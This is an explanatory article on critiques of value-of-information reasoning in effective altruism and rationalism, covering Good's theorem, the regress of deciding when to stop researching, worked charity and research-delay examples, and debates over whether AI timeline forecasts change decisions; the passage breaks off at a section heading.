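# Critiques of value-of-information arguments in effective altruism and rationalism

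## What is the value of information, and when is information worth its cost?

The value of information (VOI) is a measure from decision theory of how much learning something before acting improves a choice. Effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities, often cite it as a reason to do more research, run a trial or wait. Effective altruists try to work out which uses of money and time do the most good, and they choose among causes on that basis, which the encyclopedia entry *Effective altruism* calls "cause neutrality". Rationalists here are the people around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and deciding well. Objections to their use of VOI are scattered across forum posts, comment threads and philosophy papers, and many of the people who raise them never use the term.

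Both communities rely heavily on expected value. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing therefore has an expected value of $30. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) sets out the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, on which a person should choose an act with the highest expected value.

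VOI follows from expected value in one step. LessWrong's *Value of Information*, a reference page on the forum, defines it as "how much answering a question allows a decision-maker to improve its decision". More exactly, it is the expected value of choosing after a signal arrives, minus the expected value of the best act now:

VOI = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ E[U(a) | eₖ] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here the eₖ are the possible results of a study, a is an act, U(a) is the good that the act does, and E stands for expected value. The first term is the expected value of the best act given each result, averaged over the results according to their probabilities. The second term is the value the decision-maker can expect without the study.

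### Two charities

A hypothetical example illustrates the formula. A funder has $1 million to give to one of two charities. Charity A is known to do 10 units of good per dollar. Charity B does 20 units per dollar if its programme works and 4 if it doesn't, and the funder thinks there is a 25% chance that it works. B's expected value is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8 units per dollar, so without more information the funder should give to A.

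Suppose the funder could learn for certain whether B's programme works. There is a one in four chance that it does, in which case the money goes to B and does 20 units of good per dollar. Otherwise it stays with A and does 10. The average is 12.5 units per dollar, an improvement of 2.5, which over the whole budget does as much good as giving A another $250,000. This is the value of perfect information, and no real study can be worth more. The limit follows from a general result that Pettigrew gives. Under the conditions set out below, evidence that is at least as informative as some other evidence is worth at least as much in expectation. The funder can therefore decline a $300,000 study of B without examining its methods, even if the study would be definitive.

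Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not B's programme works. It reports success with probability 0.35 (0.25 × 0.8 from true successes, plus 0.75 × 0.2 from false alarms). After such a report, the chance that the programme works rises from 25% to about 57%, B's expected value rises to about 13.1, and the money goes to B. After a negative report, it goes to A. The average is 11.1 units per dollar, and the gain of 1.1 is worth as much as giving A another $110,000. A study with 80% accuracy therefore provides less than half the value of a perfect one. In this example, a study that is right 64% of the time is worth nothing, because even a positive report would leave B looking worse than A.

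A study's value also depends on uptake, the chance that the decision-maker acts on its findings. If there is a one in ten chance that this funder acts on the study, the study's value falls from $110,000 to $11,000. If the study costs $30,000, the result is a net loss of $19,000, though a calculation that ignored uptake would have shown a net gain of $80,000.

Doubling the budget doubles every figure, because the same answer can guide any amount of spending. If the chance that B's programme works were one in a hundred, even perfect information would be worth only $10,000. If B's best case were 9 instead of 20, VOI would be zero at any budget and any accuracy, because no answer would change where the money goes. The question would then lack decision relevance, which means having possible answers that would lead someone to choose differently. The funder has to weigh any remaining value against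 the price of the study and the cost of delay, meaning the good forgone by waiting to decide.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that information never lowers expected value if it is free and arrives without delay. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts the puzzle Good was trying to solve, which came from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that a champion jockey will ride it, and a different one given that fact and many others. If each probability is correct relative to its evidence, why bet on the second? Good answered that the bettor can expect to do at least as well with more evidence, and often better. Frank Ramsey had already written a version of this result in an unpublished note, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published one in 1931.

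The proof is that a funder who looks first can pick a different act for each possible result, while one who doesn't look has to pick a single act for all of them. The first funder can always match the second by ignoring the result. In the formula, a sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums. The first funder does strictly better in expectation whenever some result she thinks possible would make her original choice no longer the best.

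This benefit is only in expectation. True evidence can still mislead, as an example from Pettigrew shows. Someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her whatever the weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7. So she plans to stay in. Then she learns, correctly, that it isn't raining. Going out now averages 10, so she goes out. But it is windy, and she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had by staying in.

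The theorem also has conditions, several of which Skyrms makes explicit in *The Value of Knowledge*. The information must be free. Gathering it must not disturb the thing in question, as happens in a film Skyrms uses as an illustration, where Costello has the job of keeping a match dry and lights it to make sure it is. The person must also be certain that she will update her probabilities by the standard Bayesian rule (conditionalization) and then choose the best act according to those new probabilities. Pettigrew adds that the evidence must be true, and that the propositions she might learn must divide up the possibilities without overlap. The proof also assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on which act she chooses.

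Philosophers and economists have found failures on nearly all of these points. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several, including Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 demonstration that when someone learns a fact, other people's responses can reduce welfare. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das (2023) shows that if an inquiry is bound to raise a person's confidence in a claim whether or not it is true, then by her own current estimate she does better on some bets by choosing before she looks. A 2018 LessWrong post by the user Diffractor, *VOI is Only Nonnegative When Information is Uncorrelated With Future Action*, concerns cases in which what an agent sees is correlated with what she will later do.

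Another condition is that the person has precise probabilities. Suppose she has only a range of probabilities and judges each act by its lowest expected value across the range. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves that free information can then have negative value if she must act on the signal, but not if she may ignore it. The paper adds that people who use VOI to set research priorities are always free not to act on inconclusive evidence.

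For a funder comparing two charities, most of these failures are probably curiosities, but ordinary research always breaks the first condition because it is never free. Good himself specified that the cost must be negligible, and his theorem doesn't cover cases where it isn't. Even when information is free, the theorem shows only that it does no harm, not that it has any value. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* argues that even "look before you leap" is the wrong lesson. On their view, you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking is rational only when it is a way to do that. Their argument is about the theorem's foundations, but it also gives funders a good practical test, since a funder who would give to charity A regardless of a study's results has nothing to gain from reading it.

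### From LessWrong to effective altruism

The calculation was in textbooks by the 1960s. Vaniver introduced it on LessWrong in November 2011 with *Value of Information: Four Examples*, which begins with a bet on a coin that has chewing gum stuck to one face. The pseudonymous writer Gwern published *Value of Information: 8 examples* in May 2012. Both posts teach the calculation through worked examples. Vaniver's post later appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in a series that republished old LessWrong posts for that audience.

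Within effective altruism, Askell (2017) argued in *The Moral Value of Information* that, other things equal, a donor should favour the intervention with less evidence behind it. She was responding to a worry raised by the charity evaluator GiveWell that explicit expected-value calculations seem not to penalise ignorance, so that a wild guess with a high number attached beats a solid estimate with a slightly lower one. Many people conclude from this that the donor should favour the intervention with more evidence.

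Her central idea is resilience, which is how little new evidence would change a probability estimate. For example, the right probability of heads on the next flip is 50% both for a coin that nobody has tested and for a coin that has been flipped a million times and landed heads about half the time. Five heads in a row would shift the first estimate a good deal but barely change the second. Research is more likely to change less resilient estimates, so it tends to be worth more for them.

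She then works through a medical case. Two diseases look alike. Drug A cures one and drug B cures the other. Each costs $100 and gives 10 extra years of life to the right patient and none to the wrong one, so either gives 5 years on average. Drug C, also $100, works on both diseases, and after a single trial the estimate for it is 6 years. Doctors going by expected value prescribe C. If a test could tell the diseases apart for $60, then $160 would buy a patient 10 years, against 9.6 years for the same money spent on drug C, so the test is just worth buying at $60 but not at $70.

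Without such a test, the doctors could still learn more about drug C. Suppose that it gives either 2 years or 10, with even odds, and that a $5,000 trial would show which. If it gives 10, nothing changes. If it gives 2, the doctors switch to A or B and their patients get 5 years instead. The trial therefore adds an average of 1.5 years for every future patient. Askell says that the trial beats prescribing once there are more than 2,000 patients, but her own figures imply a much lower threshold. Spending $5,000 on drug C buys 50 treatments and 300 expected years, and the trial adds that many years after 200 patients. A further trial of A or B would be worth almost nothing, because those estimates are already resilient.

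Askell argues that exploring is most worthwhile when an option has high expected value but low resilience, when people can use the answer repeatedly, and when getting the information takes few resources and waiting does little harm. She thought that effective altruism met these conditions fairly well, as a young movement whose members expect it to last for generations. *Evidence neutrality and the moral value of information* (Askell 2019), a later book chapter, defends the general conclusion that when two interventions have equal expected value, it is better to invest in the one with less evidence, because doing so produces evidence that can guide later investments.

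The link to resilience has since become part of how the community explains the concept. EA Forum's *Value of information* notes that VOI is usually higher when the relevant probabilities are less resilient, and cites her talk. There are exceptions, because an estimate can be very shaky even when no plausible revision would change the choice. For example, a charity might do anything from 1 to 9 units of good per dollar, but if the alternative does 10, the alternative is better in every case.

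In *Amanda Askell on tackling the ethics of infinity* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Askell extended the argument. She compared insecticide-treated bed nets, which many randomised trials support, with an experimental malaria programme that might do almost nothing or might be fantastic. She said the experimental programme can deserve the money even if its expected direct effect is lower, because the donor learns whether to fund it again.

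Suppose the funder choosing between the two charities can learn about B only by giving it $50,000 and watching what happens. B does 2 units less per dollar than A on average, so the grant sacrifices as much good as $10,000 would do at A. If the results are right 80% of the time and the funder acts on them, the remaining $950,000 does 1.1 units more per dollar on average, a gain equal to what $104,500 would do at A. The gain is about ten times the loss, even though B looked like the worse charity. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the funder acts on the results, the expected gain falls to $10,450 and the grant barely breaks even.

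Wiblin, who was interviewing Askell, accepted the reasoning "as long as you're getting a good measurement of what the impact is", but doubted that this would hold for the long-run effects of our actions. The problem there is cluelessness, which means having no justified view on which of two acts has better consequences overall. He thought people might do a great deal of work and end up just as clueless. Askell agreed that gathering information would not solve that problem, but thought any information people could get about very long-run effects would be especially valuable.

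## When does "more research" become a way of putting off a decision?

One condition Askell attached to her case for exploring was that waiting does little harm. That condition is easy to forget when people talk about VOI without calculating it. Someone who says a project needs more research because the value of information is high must also be able to say which decision the research would inform, what she would do without it, what would be lost by waiting, and when the research would end. Otherwise her claim supports any amount of research on any question. In *How to do research that matters*, Sarek writes that when researchers end with "more research is needed", their work may affect no decision, and the next researcher often has to go through the same facts again to reach a conclusion.

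The value lost to delay is probably the easiest of these to overlook, because it isn't recorded as an expense. A hypothetical project is worth 100 if it starts today and loses 5 for each month of waiting. Studying it before starting adds 12 in the first month, and each later month adds half as much as the month before.

| Months of study | Total gain from study | Lost to delay | Value of the project |
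| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 107 |
| 2 | 18 | 10 | 108 |
| 3 | 21 | 15 | 106 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 20 | 102.5 |
| 5 | 23.25 | 25 | 98.25 |
| 6 | 23.6 | 30 | 93.6 |

Two months of study is best, because the third month yields information worth 3 but costs 5. After six months, the project is worth less than if it had started immediately with no study, even though every month taught something. A person who asks each month only whether there is more to learn will never stop, because the answer will always be yes.

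She should instead ask whether she would gain more from the next month of research than she would lose by waiting. The answer depends as much on the loss from delay as on the quality of the research. Three months of study would be best if she lost 2 units of value for each month of delay, but she should start immediately if she lost 13.

### Programmes run "for the info value"

Organisers of university effective altruism groups sometimes run an unusual programme "for the info value", meaning they don't expect much from it but will at least find out whether it works. In January 2023, organisers at Harvard published an account of one such trial that failed.

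The organisers had been running a reading group on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. Each student had an assigned group, discussion leader and meeting time. About 60% of those who signed up came to the first meeting, and about 15% finished. The organisers then switched to two large weekly meetings with pizza and let people come to either, which saved the organisers a lot of work. About 50 people signed up, and about 20% of them came in the first week and 10% finished. The organisers concluded that people don't turn up unless someone expects them and would notice their absence.

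In their view, a trial of this kind is informative only if the people running it try to do it well, and then process and share what they learn. Organisers often run pilots cheaply and skip the details. A badly staffed pilot that succeeds is good evidence for the idea, but if it fails, nobody can tell whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Groups also post about their successes much more often than their failures, so other groups may repeat the same mistakes.

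The Harvard trial was relevant to a real decision about which format to use in later terms, but the evidence is fairly thin. There was no control group, so the only comparison is with earlier terms, and the post dates the trial to spring 2022 in one place and autumn 2022 in another. The fall in first-week attendance is hard to attribute to chance, since 50 sign-ups at the old rate would have brought about 30 people and only about 10 came. But about 5 people finished, against an expected 7 or 8, and that difference could easily be chance. The organisers also mention that a surprising number of people weren't free on either day, a problem unrelated to accountability. The trial gave them good reason to drop the new format, but it supports their explanation of why the format failed less strongly.

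### Waiting for certainty

Someone choosing a career can go on thinking about it for years. *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty* (Lewis, 2023) argues that people in this position tend to make the mistake of waiting until they feel confident, which on many hard questions never happens.

He imagines being 60% confident that he should go to medical school. If he expects a gap year of reflection to move that figure by about 20 percentage points, there is roughly a 30% chance that he would end up thinking medical school was the wrong choice, so the year may be worth taking. Suppose he takes it and ends up at 58%, now expecting another year to move him by only about 5 points. He is no more certain than before, but his estimate is much more resilient. A second year would have only about a 6% chance of reversing his view, if we take the example's probability distribution at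 face value, so he should decide now.

This is value-of-information reasoning that again counts the downsides of delay, and it seems right as far as it goes. One difficulty is that people have to judge how resilient their own estimates are. An estimate can stop changing because the evidence is exhausted, or because the person keeps going over the same three considerations. In the second case, talking to someone new might change it a lot.

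### The regress problem

Value-of-information (VOI) estimates face a regress problem. Suppose someone wants to estimate whether another month of study is worth it. The estimate takes time and might change whether she does the study, so it has a VOI of its own, and she could ask whether that VOI justifies the time. Answering that question also takes time, and so on without end.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised a version of it in 1967, in a passage that Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, uses as an epigraph. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit in order to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Holly Smith put a similar question in the title of a 1991 chapter,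 *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?*

Computer scientists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to build programs that allocate resources to their own reasoning. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources a program uses to decide how to solve a problem are no longer available for solving it, so the programmer has to work out how to divide them. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes that division as another reasoning problem, which leads to an unbounded series of problems, each requiring more computation than the last. The paper concludes that optimal reasoning about reasoning is "utterly impractical" and turns to approximations.

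In daily life, people do stop deliberating at some point. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin treats the philosophical problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

### Time limits

A practical answer is to cap the time spent on research. David Manheim wrote his dissertation on VOI and tried to use some of its formal methods, including Bayesian networks and simulations. In *When To Find More Information*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he tells readers they will live far happier lives if they "never actually use them". He still thinks people should approach basically every question that matters in terms of VOI, but mostly informally.

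He suggests first spending five seconds on whether more information would help. If something useful is easy to get, he suggests getting it. If it's unclear what you need to know or how hard it would be to find out, he suggests spending another five minutes, timed by the clock, on a short list of questions about what you are deciding, what you don't know that matters, whether knowing it would change your decision, how you could find out, and whether the answer is worth what it takes to get it.

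A commenter objected that the last question is the tricky one and asked for rules of thumb. Manheim replied that it can make sense to spend up to about 5% of what is at stake. He puts the difference between a good and a bad career choice at a couple of million dollars, which could justify a year or two of exploring. He would first set aside any uncertainty that wouldn't change the choice even if it were fully resolved, then look for easy ways to reduce the others. A summer internship in finance might settle whether you would enjoy the work, but a 15-minute conversation with someone in the field might move your estimate of the chance that you would from 50% to 90% or 10%. If it still isn't clear whether further analysis is worthwhile, and the decision is worth less than tens of millions of dollars, he would stop there. He advised anyone still undecided to flip a coin or just do the riskier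 thing.

Someone has to choose the five-minute and 5% limits, and can deliberate about that choice too. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) raises a similar objection to satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Some philosophers hope that satisficing stops the regress, but a satisficer has to decide what counts as good enough, and she can deliberate about that as well. Still, a time limit has a practical advantage, because a person can choose it once and use it for hundreds of decisions, which adds almost no effort to each. It will be wrong for some of them, and Manheim's willingness to spend years on a career suggests that he expects people to adjust it to the stakes.

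### Deliberating as one of the options

Harris (2021) gives a different answer in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*. His regress concerns uncertainty about which decision rules to follow. He leaves open whether his solution extends to gathering evidence, but the reasoning applies there fairly naturally.

Harris imagines Baxter, who is walking to an important presentation, exactly on time, when he sees a five-cent coin. Picking it up might take two seconds, which works out at $90 an hour, but it would also distract him. Harris thinks it isn't obvious whether Baxter should pick it up, but Baxter clearly shouldn't sit down in the gutter to decide, because he would be late and could gain at most five cents by getting the answer right.

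Baxter can take the coin, leave it, or keep deliberating. Not deciding is also a choice, and he makes it again at every moment. So every choice is forced, and Harris's rule is that when forced, you should do what seems best given your current considerations. If deliberating seems best, Baxter should deliberate for a while and then choose again. He doesn't have to complete any further level of reasoning before he can act.

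This stops the regress, because the rule never requires a calculation the person hasn't already made. But it can't make the person's current judgement any good. Someone who always thinks one more month of study looks best will follow Harris's rule perfectly and never act. Harris accepts this and says such a person is either missing the obvious or has very unusual values. Missing the obvious may not be so rare among people who enjoy research and are paid to do it.

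### Estimating one step ahead

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a more exact method. They treated each step of a program's computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final choice minus the loss from the time the step takes. Calculating that value exactly would mean considering every later step too, so *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald 1989) evaluates each step as if it were the last. This gives the ordinary VOI formula with the time loss subtracted, and the program stops when no step has a positive value.

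They showed that this assumption is "untenable in general". Even so, their program soundly beat a standard search method at Othello while examining significantly fewer positions, though both evaluated positions in the same way. The method has lasted, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of benefit and cost to software agents that operate computer interfaces.

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, explain that looking one step ahead is optimal if each step of thinking brings less improvement than the one before. Otherwise it stops too early. In the project above, returns diminish, and the one-step rule correctly stops after two months. But suppose the first three months of study added 3, 12 and 6 instead of 12, 6 and 3. The first month would then add 3 and cost 5, so under the rule the project would start at once, for a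 value of 100, even though three months of study would have raised it to 106. A cap of 5% of the stakes does even worse here, since it allows only one month of study and leaves the project at 98. Plenty of real research follows this pattern, because it takes time to learn a field before any of the results are useful.

Callaway and colleagues also tested a remedy. The true value of starting to think lies somewhere between the one-step estimate and the value of perfect information, so they had a program learn from practice how much weight to give each. In one task the program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, and could first buy up to 29 pieces of evidence. Wherever the best policy bought more than one, the learned rule did 7% to 36% better than the one-step rule, and it was never more than about 5% worse than the best policy. The program learned the weights in advance, so it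 didn't have to solve the regress for each prediction. A funder who makes similar grants every year could do something like this by recording which investigations changed her mind, but a person choosing a career once has no such record to learn from.

### Following the regress to its end

Lipman addressed the regress directly. He considered an agent who can take either $100 for certain or a prize that pays $200 unless a particular 500-digit number is prime, in which case it pays nothing. The agent could choose immediately, try to work out whether the number is prime, or first buy a book of algorithms. Each way of reducing uncertainty becomes a new option, which brings new uncertainty and further ways of reducing it. Lipman proved that this list of options eventually stops growing if it is extended far enough, which can mean beyond every finite step. The list then includes every option and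 every way of thinking about the options, and the agent picks whichever looks best.

Lipman says that the sequence belongs to the economist building the model, so the agent doesn't have to go through it. His result therefore shows, as he intended, that economists can consistently describe a limited reasoner as choosing what looks best, but it doesn't give a funder a procedure for deciding when to stop. Thorstad adds that the longer the sequence gets, the less it resembles any problem that people with limited minds face.

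Thorstad himself proposes assessing each level separately. One question is which act is best, another is how to deliberate, and perhaps another is how to choose a way of deliberating. Each is an ordinary problem, and nobody needs to solve all of them at once. People may only be capable of facing the first few. At the twelfth level it may be rational to do nothing, because any deliberation there would take too much effort and be too unreliable. On this view, a funder can be right to stop investigating even if she then makes the mistake of giving to the worse charity.

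### How much damage the regress does

The regress rules out a perfectly optimal stopping rule, meaning one that accounts for every cost of thinking, including the cost of working out the rule. It is a much smaller problem for VOI as a rough comparison, because people can often find an upper bound on the value of more research in seconds, as with Baxter's five cents. In the monthly example, no amount of study can add more than 24, the sum that the monthly gains approach. The person can see from this alone that five months of study, which cost 25, cannot be worthwhile. If she ignores every other estimate and stops only when the most she could still gain is less than the cost of another month, she will stop after three months with a project worth 106, which is 2 short of the best possible result.

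The amounts at stake also tend to fall as one goes up the levels. The funder from the earlier example could pay $30,000 for a study worth $110,000 to her. If she is inclined to buy it but thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is worthless, finding out for certain would save her $30,000 one time in ten, so it is worth at most $3,000. If a consultant offers to check for $2,000, she would gain at most $1,000 by hiring him, so the choice deserves perhaps a few minutes' thought. The amounts don't always shrink this fast. If she were inclined to turn the study down, checking could lead her to buy it, for a net gain of $80,000. But the amounts at stake can never exceed the value of perfect information about the original choice.

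An upper bound on the value of information can only rule research out, not show that a study is worth doing. When the stakes are very large, it may rule out almost nothing, and a person then has to estimate what the study would find, largely by guesswork. This guesswork is a serious weakness in many VOI arguments, but it comes from ignorance about the world and would remain even if thinking took no time or effort.

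### The case that people stop too early

None of this shows that people generally do too much research. In the monthly example, starting at once still loses 8 compared with the best plan, though this is less than the 14.4 lost by waiting six months. One LessWrong contributor complains that he often feels he has understood something long before he has, and a reply notes that a VOI calculation can just as well favor more research. Manheim's rules also tend to favor research at the start. He thinks that anyone who can't name anything worth finding out should probably think again.

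Vinding (2022), in *Research vs. non-research work to improve the world*, argues for a larger role for research into how best to improve the world and what improving it means. He says certain factors may lead people to do too little research and reflection. The Effective Altruism Forum lists the essay under the topic "Value of information".

His position is compatible with most of the objections above, because it concerns how a community should divide its effort. A community could do too little research overall while some of its members spend years on questions that two months would have settled. Evidence that research is neglected is a reason to start more of it, and perhaps to fund more people to do it, but it doesn't show whether a particular researcher's next month of study will be worth the time. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding repeats that research is often more important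 than direct action, but he also warns that work on reducing suffering in the far future can come to resemble "a game of speculative abstractions".

He also grants that the line between research and direct work isn't sharp, since people learn a lot by trying things out. The monthly example, however, assumes that all the learning happens before the project starts. If the organisers could start now and learn the same things by running the project, they would get the improvements without losing 5 a month. Waiting makes most sense when early mistakes are hard to undo, or when starting would destroy the chance to learn.

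## How often does research said to be decision-relevant change a decision?

Even a quick, cheap study is worth nothing if nobody would act on it. Researchers often describe their questions as decision-relevant, but nobody seems to have counted how often the answers change a decision. The evidence consists of a few calculations and two long debates, one about forecasts of advanced AI and one about forecasting in general. Many of the people in those debates have a job or a reputation at stake.

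*Privileging the Question*, a 2013 LessWrong post by Qiaochu_Yuan, argues that some questions get more attention than they deserve because somebody else has already raised them. The media ask whether to tighten gun control because the topic draws an audience, and academics work on whatever interested their advisers. Yuan suggests testing such questions by asking what you plan to do with the answer, and for the worst of them the reply is often "nothing".

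One commenter objected that this test conflicts with curiosity. Someone in a high-stakes job may want to ignore questions that don't bear on the problem, but universities exist partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will matter. That is a good reason to pay some people to follow their interests, but it supports every question equally, so it gives no reason to fund one study over another. A researcher who relies on it is also no longer claiming that her study bears on a decision anyone faces now. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum liked the test but thought it would be exhausting to apply to everything that competes for your attention.

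### Two calculations

A VOI calculation goes further than Yuan's test by putting a figure on what the answer is worth. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly* applies it to a funder choosing among charities that GiveWell recommends. The calculation is of how much the funder should pay to learn the exact cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

The information turned out to be worth almost nothing. It is worth buying only if the funder's budget is at least 7 trillion times its price, so a funder with $100 million could pay at most about a seven-hundredth of a cent. To meet GiveWell's bar, the other charities have to look about ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, and under the model's assumptions cash almost certainly does not beat them. This resembles the earlier case where even charity B's best result was worse than charity A's.

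A commenter agreed with the conclusion but distrusted the 7 trillion, because being confident within a model is different from being confident that the model is right. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the model is badly wrong, and that if it is, the exact figure would let the funder do 10% more good. The information would then be worth $10,000 to her, about 700 million times as much as before. That still wouldn't pay for much of a field study, so the practical conclusion holds even if the 7 trillion is wrong. But it applies only to this decision, and an aid agency deciding whether to replace food parcels with cash might gain a lot from the same information.

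In 2022, Tristan Cook built a model to estimate the value of better AI timelines, which are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. A funder trying to make that arrival go well needs them to decide how fast to spend, because money she saves may come too late to help if AI arrives soon, but can be invested and grow first if it arrives later. Cook compared two forecasts, one with a median arrival date of 2027 and one from the forecasting site Metaculus with a median of 2039. He calculated how much a funder who was certain of one forecast would gain by becoming certain of the other and changing her spending to match.

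Her chance of success, discounted for time, rose by 20% or 35%, depending on which way she switched. In a version about the community's capacity instead of its capital, the gains were 18% and 45%. These increases are relative, so a 35% gain would turn a 10% chance of success into 13.5%. But a funder whose confidence in the early forecast rose from 40% to 60% gained very little.

Cook stresses that the results depend on his guesses about many parameters. They also show the benefit of completely reversing a funder's view, so a funder who sees a one in ten chance that research would do this should expect only about a tenth of that benefit. The model therefore gives a funder some reason to pay for research that could overturn a confident forecast, but little reason to refine an uncertain one. Cook found the largest potential gains for people already convinced that AI will come soon, who presumably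 think a reversal unlikely.

### The dispute over AI timelines

Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people may overrate research on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Surveys and reports had already established that AGI this century was plausible, and he doubted that more of them would persuade the people who still disagreed. He also thought most useful actions, such as improving risk assessment and getting competent people into companies and governments, were the same for any reasonable range of dates. He made an exception for extremes such as one year versus a hundred.

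His most interesting evidence is a forecast that came true. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't help them prepare very much, because people still had to analyse each system as it appeared and coordinate with other organisations. In about a decade of policy work, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped much. This is one person's recollection, but it is about actual decisions, which is rare in this debate.

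Carl Shulman replied that some decisions are large enough for the date of AGI to matter. Effective altruists could spend nearly all their money on a single project, such as backing a preferred AI lab. If the chance of AGI in the next ten years doubles, so does the amount they can justify spending on a result that is useful only if AGI arrives in that time. A more general point from the exchange was that a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage doubted that the case for backing a lab was as sensitive to timelines as it looked, but said he would probably include it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post.

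In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, johnswentworth (2022) made a narrower argument. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He estimated that implementing, testing and deploying the best current idea would take about 18 months. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred. He put the threshold for recruiting and training new researchers at about five years.

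Daniel Paleka objected that timelines are closely linked to whether the first dangerous systems will resemble current ones, and that methods for understanding today's systems might fail completely on others. johnswentworth agreed that the resemblance matters but thought people should study it directly. Zach Stein-Perlman said that people in policy do find timelines relevant to their decisions. johnswentworth asked which decisions, and someone referred him to Shulman's examples. He replied that even buying up chip companies would start to look clearly sensible only if AGI were about five years away.

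In 2025, Holly Elmore argued that people should choose plans that work under many AI timelines. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI, and a pause was her main example, so her advice favours her own organisation's work. Commenters listed choices that they thought did depend on when advanced AI arrives, including whether to go to graduate school, when philanthropists should spend their money, and which US political party to build influence with, since a new presidential term begins in January 2029. Elmore accepted that career planning is one of the better reasons to think about timelines.

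She also described people who gave up projects that might not reach their peak until 2029, then spent months looking for something faster that was usually worse. In her view, forecasts changed these decisions for the worse. Good's theorem applies only to people who respond correctly to what they learn, and treating a median date as a deadline is a mistake. If there is an even chance that AGI arrives by 2028, it is equally likely to arrive later, when the project could still have its full effect. So a count of changed decisions would overstate the value of research unless it also recorded whether the changes were improvements.

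### What a changed forecast alters

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives the most specific list of choices that depend on timelines. It considers three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| Choice | When it is more valuable |
| --- | --- |
| Investing in today's leading AI companies | 2027 |
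| Making detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | 2027 |
| Outreach to high-school and college students | 2035 or 2045 |
| Supporting candidates for state or junior national office | 2035 or 2045 |
| Building a strong AI safety field in China | 2035 or 2045 |

The right response also depends on who is choosing. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced people who can start immediately on reducing the risk of AI takeover should concentrate on the 2027 case. Funders probably have more influence in the 2035 case, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. Forethought also estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Cutting the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Many other strategies are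 useful across all three dates.

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which had published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, moved its well-known forecast sharply towards the earliest of these dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI.

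Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and is calling for a pause. That is within johnswentworth's 18 months, so by his argument an alignment researcher who believes the forecast should now consider implementing the best available idea instead of looking for a better one. The forecast also weakens the case for training that takes five years, and for helping someone win a first state office in the hope that she rises later. It makes much less difference to Brundage's list, since he already wanted those things done as quickly as possible. The case for a pause doesn't depend on the exact date either, but a near date makes it more urgent.

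The date when AI can do research even affects which research is worth doing. *Which questions can't we punt* proposes excluding questions that people can leave to more advanced AI and concentrating on what humans need to understand in the next few years. If AI that can do research arrives in 2027, people can leave more questions to it but will have less time to answer the rest.

It is hard to tell when a forecast like this has become resilient. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more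 confident. Someone following Lewis's advice could reasonably have stopped deliberating then, three months before the large revision. But a reader who ignored the smaller updates would probably have lost little, because few of the choices in the table depend on a difference of a few months.

### The dispute over forecasting

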